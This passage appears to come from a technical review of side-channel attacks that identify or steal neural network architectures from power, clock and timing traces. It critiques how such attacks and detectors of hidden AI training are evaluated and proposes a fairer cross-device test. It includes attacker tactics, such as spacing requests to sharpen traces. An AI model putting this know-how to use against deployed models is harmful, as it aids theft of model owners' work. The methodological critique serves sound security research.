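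DeepTheft uses the batch size to estimate the number of kernels in a layer, so a batch of unknown size could cause errors. If the attacker submits 128 images and the server adds 64 from another customer, every layer does 1.5 times as much work as the attacker expects. A first layer with 64 kernels then looks like one with 96, which rounds to 128. This error doubles the assumed number of input channels in the second layer, so the estimate there is 0.75 times the true number of kernels, which rounds to the right answer. In the third layer, the kernel count is doubled, as in the first. In a plain chain of convolutions, the attack would get every other layer wrong.

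Different networks may also run in turn on the same GPU. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre in which customers' requests have priority and other jobs use the remaining capacity. A trace from such a GPU could switch between networks whenever demand changes, which is harder to deal with than the steady background noise discussed earlier.

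*Energon* imitates a busy data centre by running 100 inferences of one transformer in succession on an NVIDIA A40. This keeps the GPU busy, but all the work comes from the same network.

### One model on several GPUs

Operators often split a large model across several GPUs, so an attacker who reads one card's sensor observes only part of the computation. During training, the GPUs compute at the same time, then draw less power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues cite published figures of about 30% for the drop in power, but they found that the training cycle on a single A100 changed its draw of about 370 W by only 0.4%. Single-card traces used to train a classifier would therefore barely show the most visible feature of a large training run.

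The rhythm of training becomes easier to detect as more GPUs run in step. Synchronised changes in power grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, N, whereas independent changes grow only with √N. Across 10,000 GPUs, the synchronised part is 10,000 times as large as on one GPU, and the independent part is about 100 times as large. A meter on a whole building may therefore detect training better than a sensor on one GPU. It is probably much worse for identifying a network, because it measures the combined power of every job in the building.

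### When the right answer is not on the list

In a closed-world test, every network tested belongs to a class in the classifier's training data, but a real target may not. An ordinary classifier still assigns the target to the class that fits best, and its confidence can be high. Suppose the only classes are ResNet-50 and VGG16, and the trace of a custom network fits both badly but fits ResNet-50 20 times better. A classifier that converts the fit into probabilities reports ResNet-50 with 95% confidence.

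*CWD* (2022), which classifies cloud programs and not neural networks, shows how a classifier can mislabel unfamiliar programs as ones it knows. Its classifier was 93% accurate on four known programs. It labeled an unfamiliar program for Bayesian statistics as "AI-benchmark" every time. It labeled an unfamiliar database as the blogging software WordPress 67% of the time and as the database MySQL the rest of the time.

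One remedy is to give the classifier a "none of these" option. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) includes one in a system that uses 5G radio scheduling data, rather than power, to try to identify whether a device is training a convolutional, recurrent or transformer network. In the open-world setting, the system must assign background traffic and unfamiliar workloads to a class called "Others". The paper reports an F1 score of 0.930 for identifying the family, but that figure alone does not show how often the system rejects an unknown instead of assigning it to a known family.

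None of the studies described earlier that identify networks from power reports a test on networks the classifier was not trained to recognize. Attacks that recover the architecture need a list of layer types instead of a list of networks. DeepTheft distinguishes seven types of operation, so it would have to mislabel an attention layer, the main component of a transformer, as one of those seven.

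### Pruned, quantised and compiled networks

Owners often modify a network before they deploy it, usually to make it faster. Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Removing whole kernels makes a layer smaller and faster, but if the owner only sets scattered weights to zero, most hardware still performs the multiplications and the trace may hardly change. Quantising stores the weights in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts a layer's data to a quarter, which can make memory-bound layers up to four times as fast, while other layers may speed up less. The layers' relative durations then change, much as they do on a different GPU model. Compiling can merge layers or replace the routines that compute them.

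*Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services* (Malan, Peluso and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of how much changing a network's size matters. The researchers used the processor's clock frequency, not power, to tell 12 networks apart, including four versions of MobileNet-V1 with different numbers of kernels. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the full version took 27.9 ms per image and a narrower one, MobileNet-V1-0.50, took 9.7 ms. MobileNet-V3-small, which has a different design and almost twice as many layers, took 10.2 ms. On this computer, the classifier mainly confused MobileNet-V1-0.50 and MobileNet-V3-small with each other. A network that its owner has made smaller may therefore resemble a network of a different design more than it resembles the original.

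All 12 networks used 8-bit numbers, so the experiment does not show whether a classifier trained on full-precision networks would recognise quantised ones. The most direct test of modified networks using power measurements is still Arefin and Serwadda's on the RTX 2060, where a classifier trained only on the originals put variants in the right family 42% of the time.

### The same argument about websites

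Researchers have argued about closed-world tests for longer in website fingerprinting, where an attacker tries to infer from encrypted traffic which site someone is visiting, usually through the anonymity network Tor. These tests assume that the person visits only sites the attacker has profiled. Critics object that the web is far larger than any such list. Defenders reply that an attacker may care about only a few sites and can treat all others as background.

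*Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) calls the open-world setting more realistic and tests it by adding traffic from many unmonitored sites to the training data as one extra class. It also varies the amount of this traffic used in training. It scores the classifier mainly by precision and recall, because most alarms can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low.

Attacking a neural network is in one respect easier than identifying websites, because there are far fewer popular architectures than websites. But background examples are harder to collect. A program can visit thousands of sites automatically, whereas an attacker who wants traces of thousands of unusual networks has to design or find them and run each one on suitable hardware.

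### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a detector looks for one particular network. It raises an alarm for 95% of the jobs that run this network and for 5% of the jobs that don't. If the network accounts for 1 job in 100, then among 10,000 jobs there are 100 real targets and 9,900 others. The detector catches 95 of the targets and raises 495 false alarms, so it is right in 95 of 590 alarms, or about 16%. In general, if t is the share of targets it catches, f the false-positive rate and p the proportion of jobs that are targets,

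share of correct alarms = t · p / (t · p + f · (1 − p))

The effect is just as strong for published detectors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine signals from NVIDIA's NVML library, including power, to decide whether a GPU is training a network. The classifier caught 98.90% of training runs, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The paper reports that 97.39% of its alarms were correct, but 62% of the runs in the data were training runs. Kimpson and colleagues, whose detector monitors the power use of a whole data centre, caught at least 96% of simulated training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table applies the formula to all three.

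| Share of jobs that are targets | Example detector | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% of alarms correct | 97% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 78% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 25% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 3% | 9% |

If the example detector's errors are independent, requiring two alarms in a row would raise the share of correct alarms from 16% to 78% when 1 job in 100 is a target. But if the detector raises a false alarm because another network resembles the target, a second check will probably raise one too.

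Kimpson and colleagues combined the results of consecutive five-minute windows over a day. In 2,000 simulated days without the large training run, the combined results gave three false alarms. They warn that false alarms in a real facility could be more strongly correlated than in their simulation.

### Evidence from a working cluster

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses recordings from a cluster that serves many researchers. The data cover 3,430 labelled jobs that trained 26 types of network, including versions of VGG, ResNet, U-Net and BERT. The cluster's GPU section has 224 machines, each with two NVIDIA V100s. Some jobs used several GPUs, so the data contain more than 17,000 separate GPU recordings.

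Power was only one of seven signals, alongside GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, free memory, used memory, and the temperatures of the GPU and its memory. Each example covered one minute, with about nine readings a second. The best classifier, a random forest, identified the network correctly 93.0% of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job. The best score for the first minute was 83.2%, probably because jobs spend that time loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for any network.

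For minutes chosen at random, the random forest scored between 90.0% and 90.9%. An attacker who does not know when a job started may therefore lose little, at least with training jobs that repeat the same steps for a long time. A follow-up, *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), describes aligning the recordings as a problem that the original tests avoided by picking a minute. The best method did not need precise alignment, though, because it reduced each minute to 28 numbers describing how much each signal varied and how the signals varied together.

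Tang and colleagues do not give a score for power alone. In a separate test with another type of classifier, the variance of power was among the three most useful features. The other two involved GPU utilisation, which an attacker with a shunt or a clamp on a power cable could not measure.

The challenge resembles a real system more in its hardware than in its jobs. The dataset's creators ran the labelled jobs themselves, using common networks, and every network in the test data also appeared in the training data. The full dataset contains more than two terabytes of records, but most have no such labels, so nobody can score a classifier's predictions about those jobs. All the labelled jobs were also training runs, whereas the attacks described earlier target trained networks in use.

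### Recognising training runs and language models

Several teams have recently tried to identify broad types of computing work instead of specific networks, mainly so that a regulator could check whether a data centre is training AI models. The classifier then has fewer categories to choose from, and those categories may apply to networks that were not in its training data.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured only power. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. Training was recognisable mainly by a brief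 dip in power when the program updates the weights, a step limited by memory speed.

The test conditions were still close to those of a laboratory. Each workload ran alone in a loop, and the inference workloads only processed prompts and generated no text. In a deployed chatbot, generating text is a large part of the work and draws less power than processing prompts, so the classifier has not yet been tested on the most common kind of inference.

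Rahman and Tajdari tested a wider range of systems, with nine GPU models and up to eight GPUs working together, and detected at least 99.6% of the multi-GPU training. Their classifier also used signals such as memory use, so the result doesn't show how well power measurements work alone. Detection in both experiments was less reliable when the operator disguised the training.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility in which one large job runs alongside eight smaller ones. Their detector follows the roughly one-second rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, like the default reading on many NVIDIA GPUs, detection fell to 32%, because the average covers a whole cycle and smooths it away. Other work with a regular rhythm, such as a large batch of inference jobs, can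 also set off the detector. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility to test the detector on, and they built the model of inference themselves. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) also describes demand for inference as varying at random, but that supports only the general shape of their model.

Telling one language model from another is harder. *Energon* found that the power traces of well-known transformers on the A40 differed visibly depending on their numbers of layers and attention heads. The identification test closest to field conditions, *PAGE404* (2026), observes data moving between CPU and GPU memory instead of power use. A classifier trained on one cloud provider's machine was tested on another provider's machine with different driver and CUDA versions. It identified 20 language models with 72% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Both machines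 had the same type of chip, and all 20 models were in the training data.

### What a patient attacker can do

An attacker may have more information than an open-world test provides. Malan and colleagues defend their list of 12 networks by arguing that developers usually take a public architecture and retrain it on their own data. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which identifies 13 networks through a processor's cache, adds that developers often leave most of the public weights unchanged, so an attacker who identifies the network may also be able to find many of its weights. Knowledge of the owner can also narrow the list of likely networks, which changes the base rate. If it raises the chance of a particular network from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, 95% of the example detector's alarms are correct instead of 16%.

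The classifier can also help an attacker when its first guess is wrong. In the least accurate of Malan's tests, it ranked the correct network first 83.5% of the time and in the top two 97.3% of the time. The attacker could then try to distinguish the two candidates another way, such as by comparing their outputs for the same images.

An attacker who can record for days can wait for a quiet night and discard the busy periods, and one who can send requests can also influence the load. When Malan and colleagues sent requests without a break, the processor stayed at its top speed for every network they examined, and the traces overlapped. They then paused for 5, 20, 50 or 100 ms between requests. Faster networks left the processor idle for a larger share of the time, so its clock speed followed a different pattern for each network. Average accuracy was 98.7% on the Raspberry Pi and 92.4% on a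 Jetson TX2. The method only works if nobody else is using the service, because other customers' requests would fill the pauses. The researchers also attacked the same devices they had profiled.

The Supercloud results suggest that combining power with other signals makes similar networks easier to tell apart. This helps less when a network is missing from the attacker's list, because even a classifier that uses seven signals has no label for that network.

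## When does a high reported score mislead?

An attack can score 99% in a test and fail on another device even when the researchers measured everything correctly. The cause may be how they divided their data, how many devices they tested or which score they reported. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten such pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the classifier had at least some help from information that would not be available in practice. The papers discussed only 22% of these flaws.

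The 30 papers cover topics such as malware and website fingerprinting, not power attacks on neural networks, so the percentages may differ for these attacks. The pitfalls are general, though, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list before designing an experiment.

### Traces from one session on both sides of the split

Suppose networks A and B draw the same power at the same temperature. A researcher records 1,000 traces of A in the morning, with the GPU at 50 °C, and 1,000 traces of B in the afternoon, when the GPU is at 70 °C. The extra heat adds 7 W to every trace of B. The average power of each trace also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 W.

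Suppose a researcher records power traces from network A while the GPU is cool and from network B while it is warm. The researcher shuffles the traces, trains a classifier on 80% of them and tests it on the rest. The classifier uses a threshold halfway between the two networks' average readings, 3.5 standard deviations from each, so it is right 99.98% of the time. But it has only learned to tell a warm GPU from a cool one. If both networks run at the same temperature the next day, its accuracy falls to 50%. If A runs on the warm GPU and B on the cool one, it is almost always wrong.

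If a researcher records network A in the morning and network B in the afternoon, a classifier can score well by detecting the difference in temperature. Shuffling the traces before splitting them hides this problem, because morning and afternoon traces end up in both the training set and the test set. Testing on a day that was not used for training can reveal it. But if A runs before B every day, the same temperature difference recurs and the score stays high. The researcher therefore also has to randomize the order of the networks, which protects against other changes during the day, such as in background programs or the position of a probe.

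Arp and colleagues demonstrated a similar mistake with Android apps. They trained two malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play. The share of malicious apps caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for the first detector and from 88.3% to 73.4% for the second. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app had been the web address play.google.com, so detection had relied partly on where the apps came from. The first detector's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten out of eleven apps were harmless.

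### Related networks and repeated choices

How to split the networks between training and testing depends on the attacker's goal. To identify a network from a list, the classifier has to train on every candidate, so the test should use copies with different weights. To recover an unknown architecture, the classifier should not train on any architecture used in the test.

When Gao and colleagues tested DeepTheft, they recorded five traces of each architecture. Their counts show that all five went into the same set, so no architecture appeared in both training and test sets. But 4,648 of the training architectures and 536 of the test architectures were ResNets, and they had made the variants by randomly adding and removing layers. Some test networks may therefore differ from a training network by only a few layers. A harder test would leave every ResNet out of the training set and then try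 to recover them, but the paper does not report one.

Information can also leak from the test set before training starts. For example, rescaling all the traces using the average of the whole dataset already uses the test traces. Choosing the classifier with the best test score can also make the reported score too high. Suppose five classifiers each have a true accuracy of 80%, and a test with 300 traces measures each with an independent error of about 2.3 percentage points. The best of the five will score about 83% on average. Arp and colleagues recommend making such choices on a separate validation set and storing the test data elsewhere until the final evaluation.

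### Ten thousand traces from one card

Ten thousand traces from one card describe one card. Suppose an attack's average accuracy over all cards of a GPU model is 80%, but its true accuracy on individual cards varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a team tests k cards with m traces each, the standard error of its estimate is

√(τ²/k + s²/(k · m))

Here τ is the standard deviation between cards, and s is the standard deviation for single traces on one card. Each answer is either right or wrong, so s is about 39 points. The table gives the result for four tests.

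| Cards | Traces per card | Error from having few traces | Error from having few cards | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.9 points | 10.0 points | 10.7 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Recording 100 traces from each of ten cards gives an estimate about three times as precise as recording 10,000 traces from one card, and takes a tenth of the time.

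In their survey, Horváth and colleagues recorded electromagnetic traces from one board running a network that classified handwritten digits, and used the traces to work out which digit the network was processing. Their classifier was right for 886 of 1,000 test traces. If those traces were independent, its accuracy on that board was within about two percentage points of 88.6%. Because all the traces came from one board, the experiment can't be used to estimate a margin of error for other boards.

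Testing a few more devices helps less than one might expect. If an attack fails on a share p of all devices, the chance that it succeeds on n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, success on 3 of 3 new devices is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%, and success on 15 of 15 with a rate of up to 18%. Lowering this upper limit below 10% requires testing 29 devices without a failure, and lowering it below 5% requires 59.

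This calculation assumes a random sample. If all the devices come from one production batch, the limit applies only to that batch. Testing on a single batch overstated how well one of the cipher attacks described earlier worked. The formula is also less suited to comparisons across GPU models, because a random sample cannot include models that NVIDIA has not yet designed.

A score can also mislead when it comes from few networks. Maia and colleagues recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 networks, or 62.5%. With a sample that small, the true rate for similar networks could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 73%. DeepTheft's 5,760 test traces come from 1,152 architectures, so they provide less evidence than traces from 5,760 different architectures would.

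### One mistake, five scores

Suppose the trace of a four-layer network contains 500 readings from a convolution, 10 from a pooling layer, 480 from a second convolution and 10 from a fully connected layer. A classifier labels 99% of the readings correctly but mislabels the last 10 as convolution, so the recovered network has no fully connected layer.

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
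| Reading accuracy | Share of readings with the right label | 99.0% |
| Weighted F1 | Average F1, with each layer type weighted by its number of readings | 98.5% |
| Levenshtein distance accuracy (LDA) | One minus the number of corrections divided by the number of layers | 75% |
| Unweighted F1 | Average F1, with every layer type counting equally | 66.5% |
| Exact match | Whether the whole sequence is right | No |

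All five scores are correct. F1 is almost perfect for convolutions and zero for fully connected layers, so the average depends on how much weight the rare type gets. DeepTheft shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It labelled 99.26% of all readings correctly, but only 94.43% of those from fully connected layers and 92.93% of those from average pooling.

A high LDA does not reveal how many networks an attack recovers perfectly. If an attack gets each layer right 99.75% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of recovering all 150 layers of a deep network is

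0.9975¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.69

About 31% of such networks would contain at least one mistake. DeepTheft, with an LDA of 99.75%, probably did much better. A chart in the paper shows that almost all the test traces had a distance of zero, so the errors must be concentrated in a few networks. If 1% of the traces contained all the errors, those traces would need about 25 corrections per 100 layers.

An attack can recover the exact sequence of layer types and still get the layer sizes wrong. Gao and colleagues found the right number of kernels for about 99% of convolutional layers, and their test networks had an average of 39 convolutional layers each. If the errors were independent, about a third of the networks would have at least one wrong kernel count. The real share may be lower, because a mistake in one layer can cause another in the next. Gao and colleagues do not report how many networks they recovered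 with every layer size correct.

Scores for the second stage of an attack can also hide failures in the first. When Gao and colleagues compared DeepTheft with Maia's classifier, they estimated layer sizes only from readings whose layer type had been identified correctly. The two attacks then scored similarly on layer sizes, even though DeepTheft was far better at finding the layers. A real attacker couldn't discard the mislabelled readings without knowing which labels were right.

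The accuracy of a copy trained with the recovered architecture can also mislead. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term fidelity for how closely a copy matches its target in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, and similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. Maia's copy of ResNet-101 and the original were each wrong on about 8% of images, but they would disagree on as many as 16.5% if they made mistakes on different images.

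### Testing a few weights and claiming the whole network

Horváth and colleagues found in their survey that researchers rarely question their assumptions about the attacker. Researchers tested most of the surveyed weight-extraction attacks on a single 3 by 3 kernel, which has nine weights, and assumed that the same method would work for networks with millions.

To check this assumption, Horváth and colleagues added random errors to the weights of trained networks and measured how well the networks still classified images. They described the size of the errors by the correlation between the original and altered weights. MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones, needed a correlation above 0.9994 to keep its classification accuracy above 77.8%. The best extraction accuracy they considered achievable at the time was 99.75%, a figure unrelated to DeepTheft's LDA.

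The two numbers look almost the same, but the difference is large. If the errors are independent of the weights, a correlation of ρ means that the ratio of the errors' standard deviation to the weights' standard deviation is

√(1/ρ² − 1)

This gives an error of 3.5% for a correlation of 0.9994 and 7.1% for 0.9975. If the achievable figure is also a correlation, MobileNet can tolerate errors only about half as large as that figure implies.

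Networks vary in how much error they tolerate, so success on one architecture is weak evidence of success on another. DenseNet-121 has more than four times as many layers as MobileNet but stayed above 80% accuracy with a correlation of only 0.997. These simulations added noise directly to the weights, whereas a real attack may recover many weights exactly and get others badly wrong.

### A baseline built for another signal

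DeepTheft's largest improvement over earlier work was against Maia's classifier on RAPL traces, where DeepTheft's LDA was 42 percentage points higher. But Maia and colleagues had designed their classifier for a sensor that takes at least 47 times as many readings a second.

The test therefore required the older classifier to keep track of much longer sequences than Maia's test signals did. Because the CPU is much slower, an average layer covers nearly ten times as many readings in the RAPL traces as in Maia's signals. Gao and colleagues do not report adjusting the classifier's settings for the longer sequences.

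Gao and colleagues tested DeepTheft with parts removed, and the results suggest another reason for the gap. Their U-Net alone had an LDA of 58.16%, only slightly better than the older classifier's 54.45%. Adding DeepTheft's second training penalty raised the U-Net's LDA to 78.19%, but the older classifier was trained without this penalty. If the penalty had helped the older classifier by the same 20 points, its LDA would have been about 74% and the gap would have shrunk to about 22 points. A fair comparison would give both classifiers the same penalty and the same amount of tuning.

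The paper presents the older classifier's result twice, once as the score of the earlier attack and once as the score of DeepTheft with everything but its LSTM removed. Both have the same LDA and reading accuracy, so they appear to be one result rather than two pieces of evidence.

Simple methods make useful baselines too. Arp and colleagues re-examined a neural network built to find security flaws in source code and found that a simple linear classifier did better on the same data. For attacks that identify a network from a list, an obvious baseline is a classifier that uses only the running time. If it scores 95% and the full attack scores 96%, most of the success comes from timing, and a cheaper sensor would probably be enough.

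### The signal may come from somewhere else

A classifier can exploit a signal without anyone knowing its source. *There's Always a Bigger Fish* (Cook, Drean and colleagues, 2022) investigates an attack that uses software timing, not power, to work out which website someone is visiting. A program in one browser tab repeatedly reads a block of memory as large as the processor's shared cache, a store of recently used data, and counts how many times it can do this in each short interval. The count falls when another tab loads a website. Researchers believed the website caused this by pushing the program's data out of the cache.

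Cook and colleagues removed the memory reads from the original attack and left a loop that only counts. On the same machine, the new version identified 95.7% of visits to 100 websites, compared with 78.4% for the original, so the attack did not need the cache. They suspected that it was detecting interrupts, which are brief pauses while the processor deals with something else, such as data arriving from the network.

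To test this idea, they added two kinds of noise. Constantly filling the cache lowered the original attack's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, whereas generating random interrupts lowered it by 23.1 points. They also ruled out other explanations for the new version's accuracy. Fixing the processor's clock speed reduced it only from 95.2% to 94.2%, and moving the attacker and the browser to separate cores reduced it to 94.0%. They then recorded events inside the operating system and found that interrupts caused more than 99% of the pauses longer than 100 nanoseconds.

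The mistake mattered most for defence, because protecting the cache would have done little to stop the attack. Making the browser's timer more random worked far better, cutting the new version's accuracy on one system from 96.6% to 5.2%.

Power attacks that rely on software could have the same problem. The program that reads RAPL runs on the same processor as the victim's network, so a demanding layer might delay its readings. Those delays could reveal something about the layers even if the energy values did not. A researcher could check by replacing every energy value with the same number while keeping the time of each reading. If the classifier still works, it is using timing. A second check is to keep the energy values but stretch all the traces to the same length, which removes the total running time. Gao and colleagues report neither check. Whether the classifier uses energy or timing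 makes little difference to the attacker, but adding noise to the energy values would not stop an attack that depends on their timing.

### A fair test across devices

Suppose a team claims that an attack trained on a few cards of one GPU model can recover architectures from other cards of the same model. The following test of this claim would avoid most of the errors above.

1. The team obtains 37 cards from several production batches and assigns them at random: five for training, three for validation and 29 for the test. It also obtains three cards of each of two other GPU models and reports those results separately.
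2. It chooses 40 test networks with trained weights, none of which appear in the training data. Ten belong to a family that the training data leave out entirely.
3. It records every test card in three sessions on different days, with the networks in a new random order each time. The software stays the same for the first two sessions. Before the third, the team updates only the driver, so that any further loss of accuracy can be measured on the same cards.
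4. It makes every choice about the classifier using the validation cards. Someone outside the team holds the test traces and runs the finished classifier on them once.
5. It runs the same test with a classifier that sees only running time, one that sees only average power, and an earlier attack that gets the same training data and tuning effort. It also tests the attack on traces with all the power values made equal.
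6. Before recording starts, it defines success on a card, for example as recovering at least 36 of the 40 networks exactly, including layer sizes, in each of the first two sessions. It publishes the score for every card, not just the average.

A test of adaptation should give the classifier only the traces that a real attacker could collect from the target. For a locked product, those are unlabelled traces of the one network it runs. The test above also covers only attacks on a network running alone, so the team would need further tests for shared servers and for identifying networks from an incomplete list.

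Recording the traces is manageable. Five traces of each network in each session add up to 600 traces per test card. At ten seconds per trace, that takes 100 minutes per card, or about 48 hours for all 29. Getting the cards is harder, but for attacks that use built-in sensors, a team could rent time on a large cluster, as Sinha and colleagues showed when they measured thousands of GPUs.

If the attack succeeds on all 29 cards, the team can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 10% of the cards from those batches. One failure among the 29 raises that limit to about 15%.
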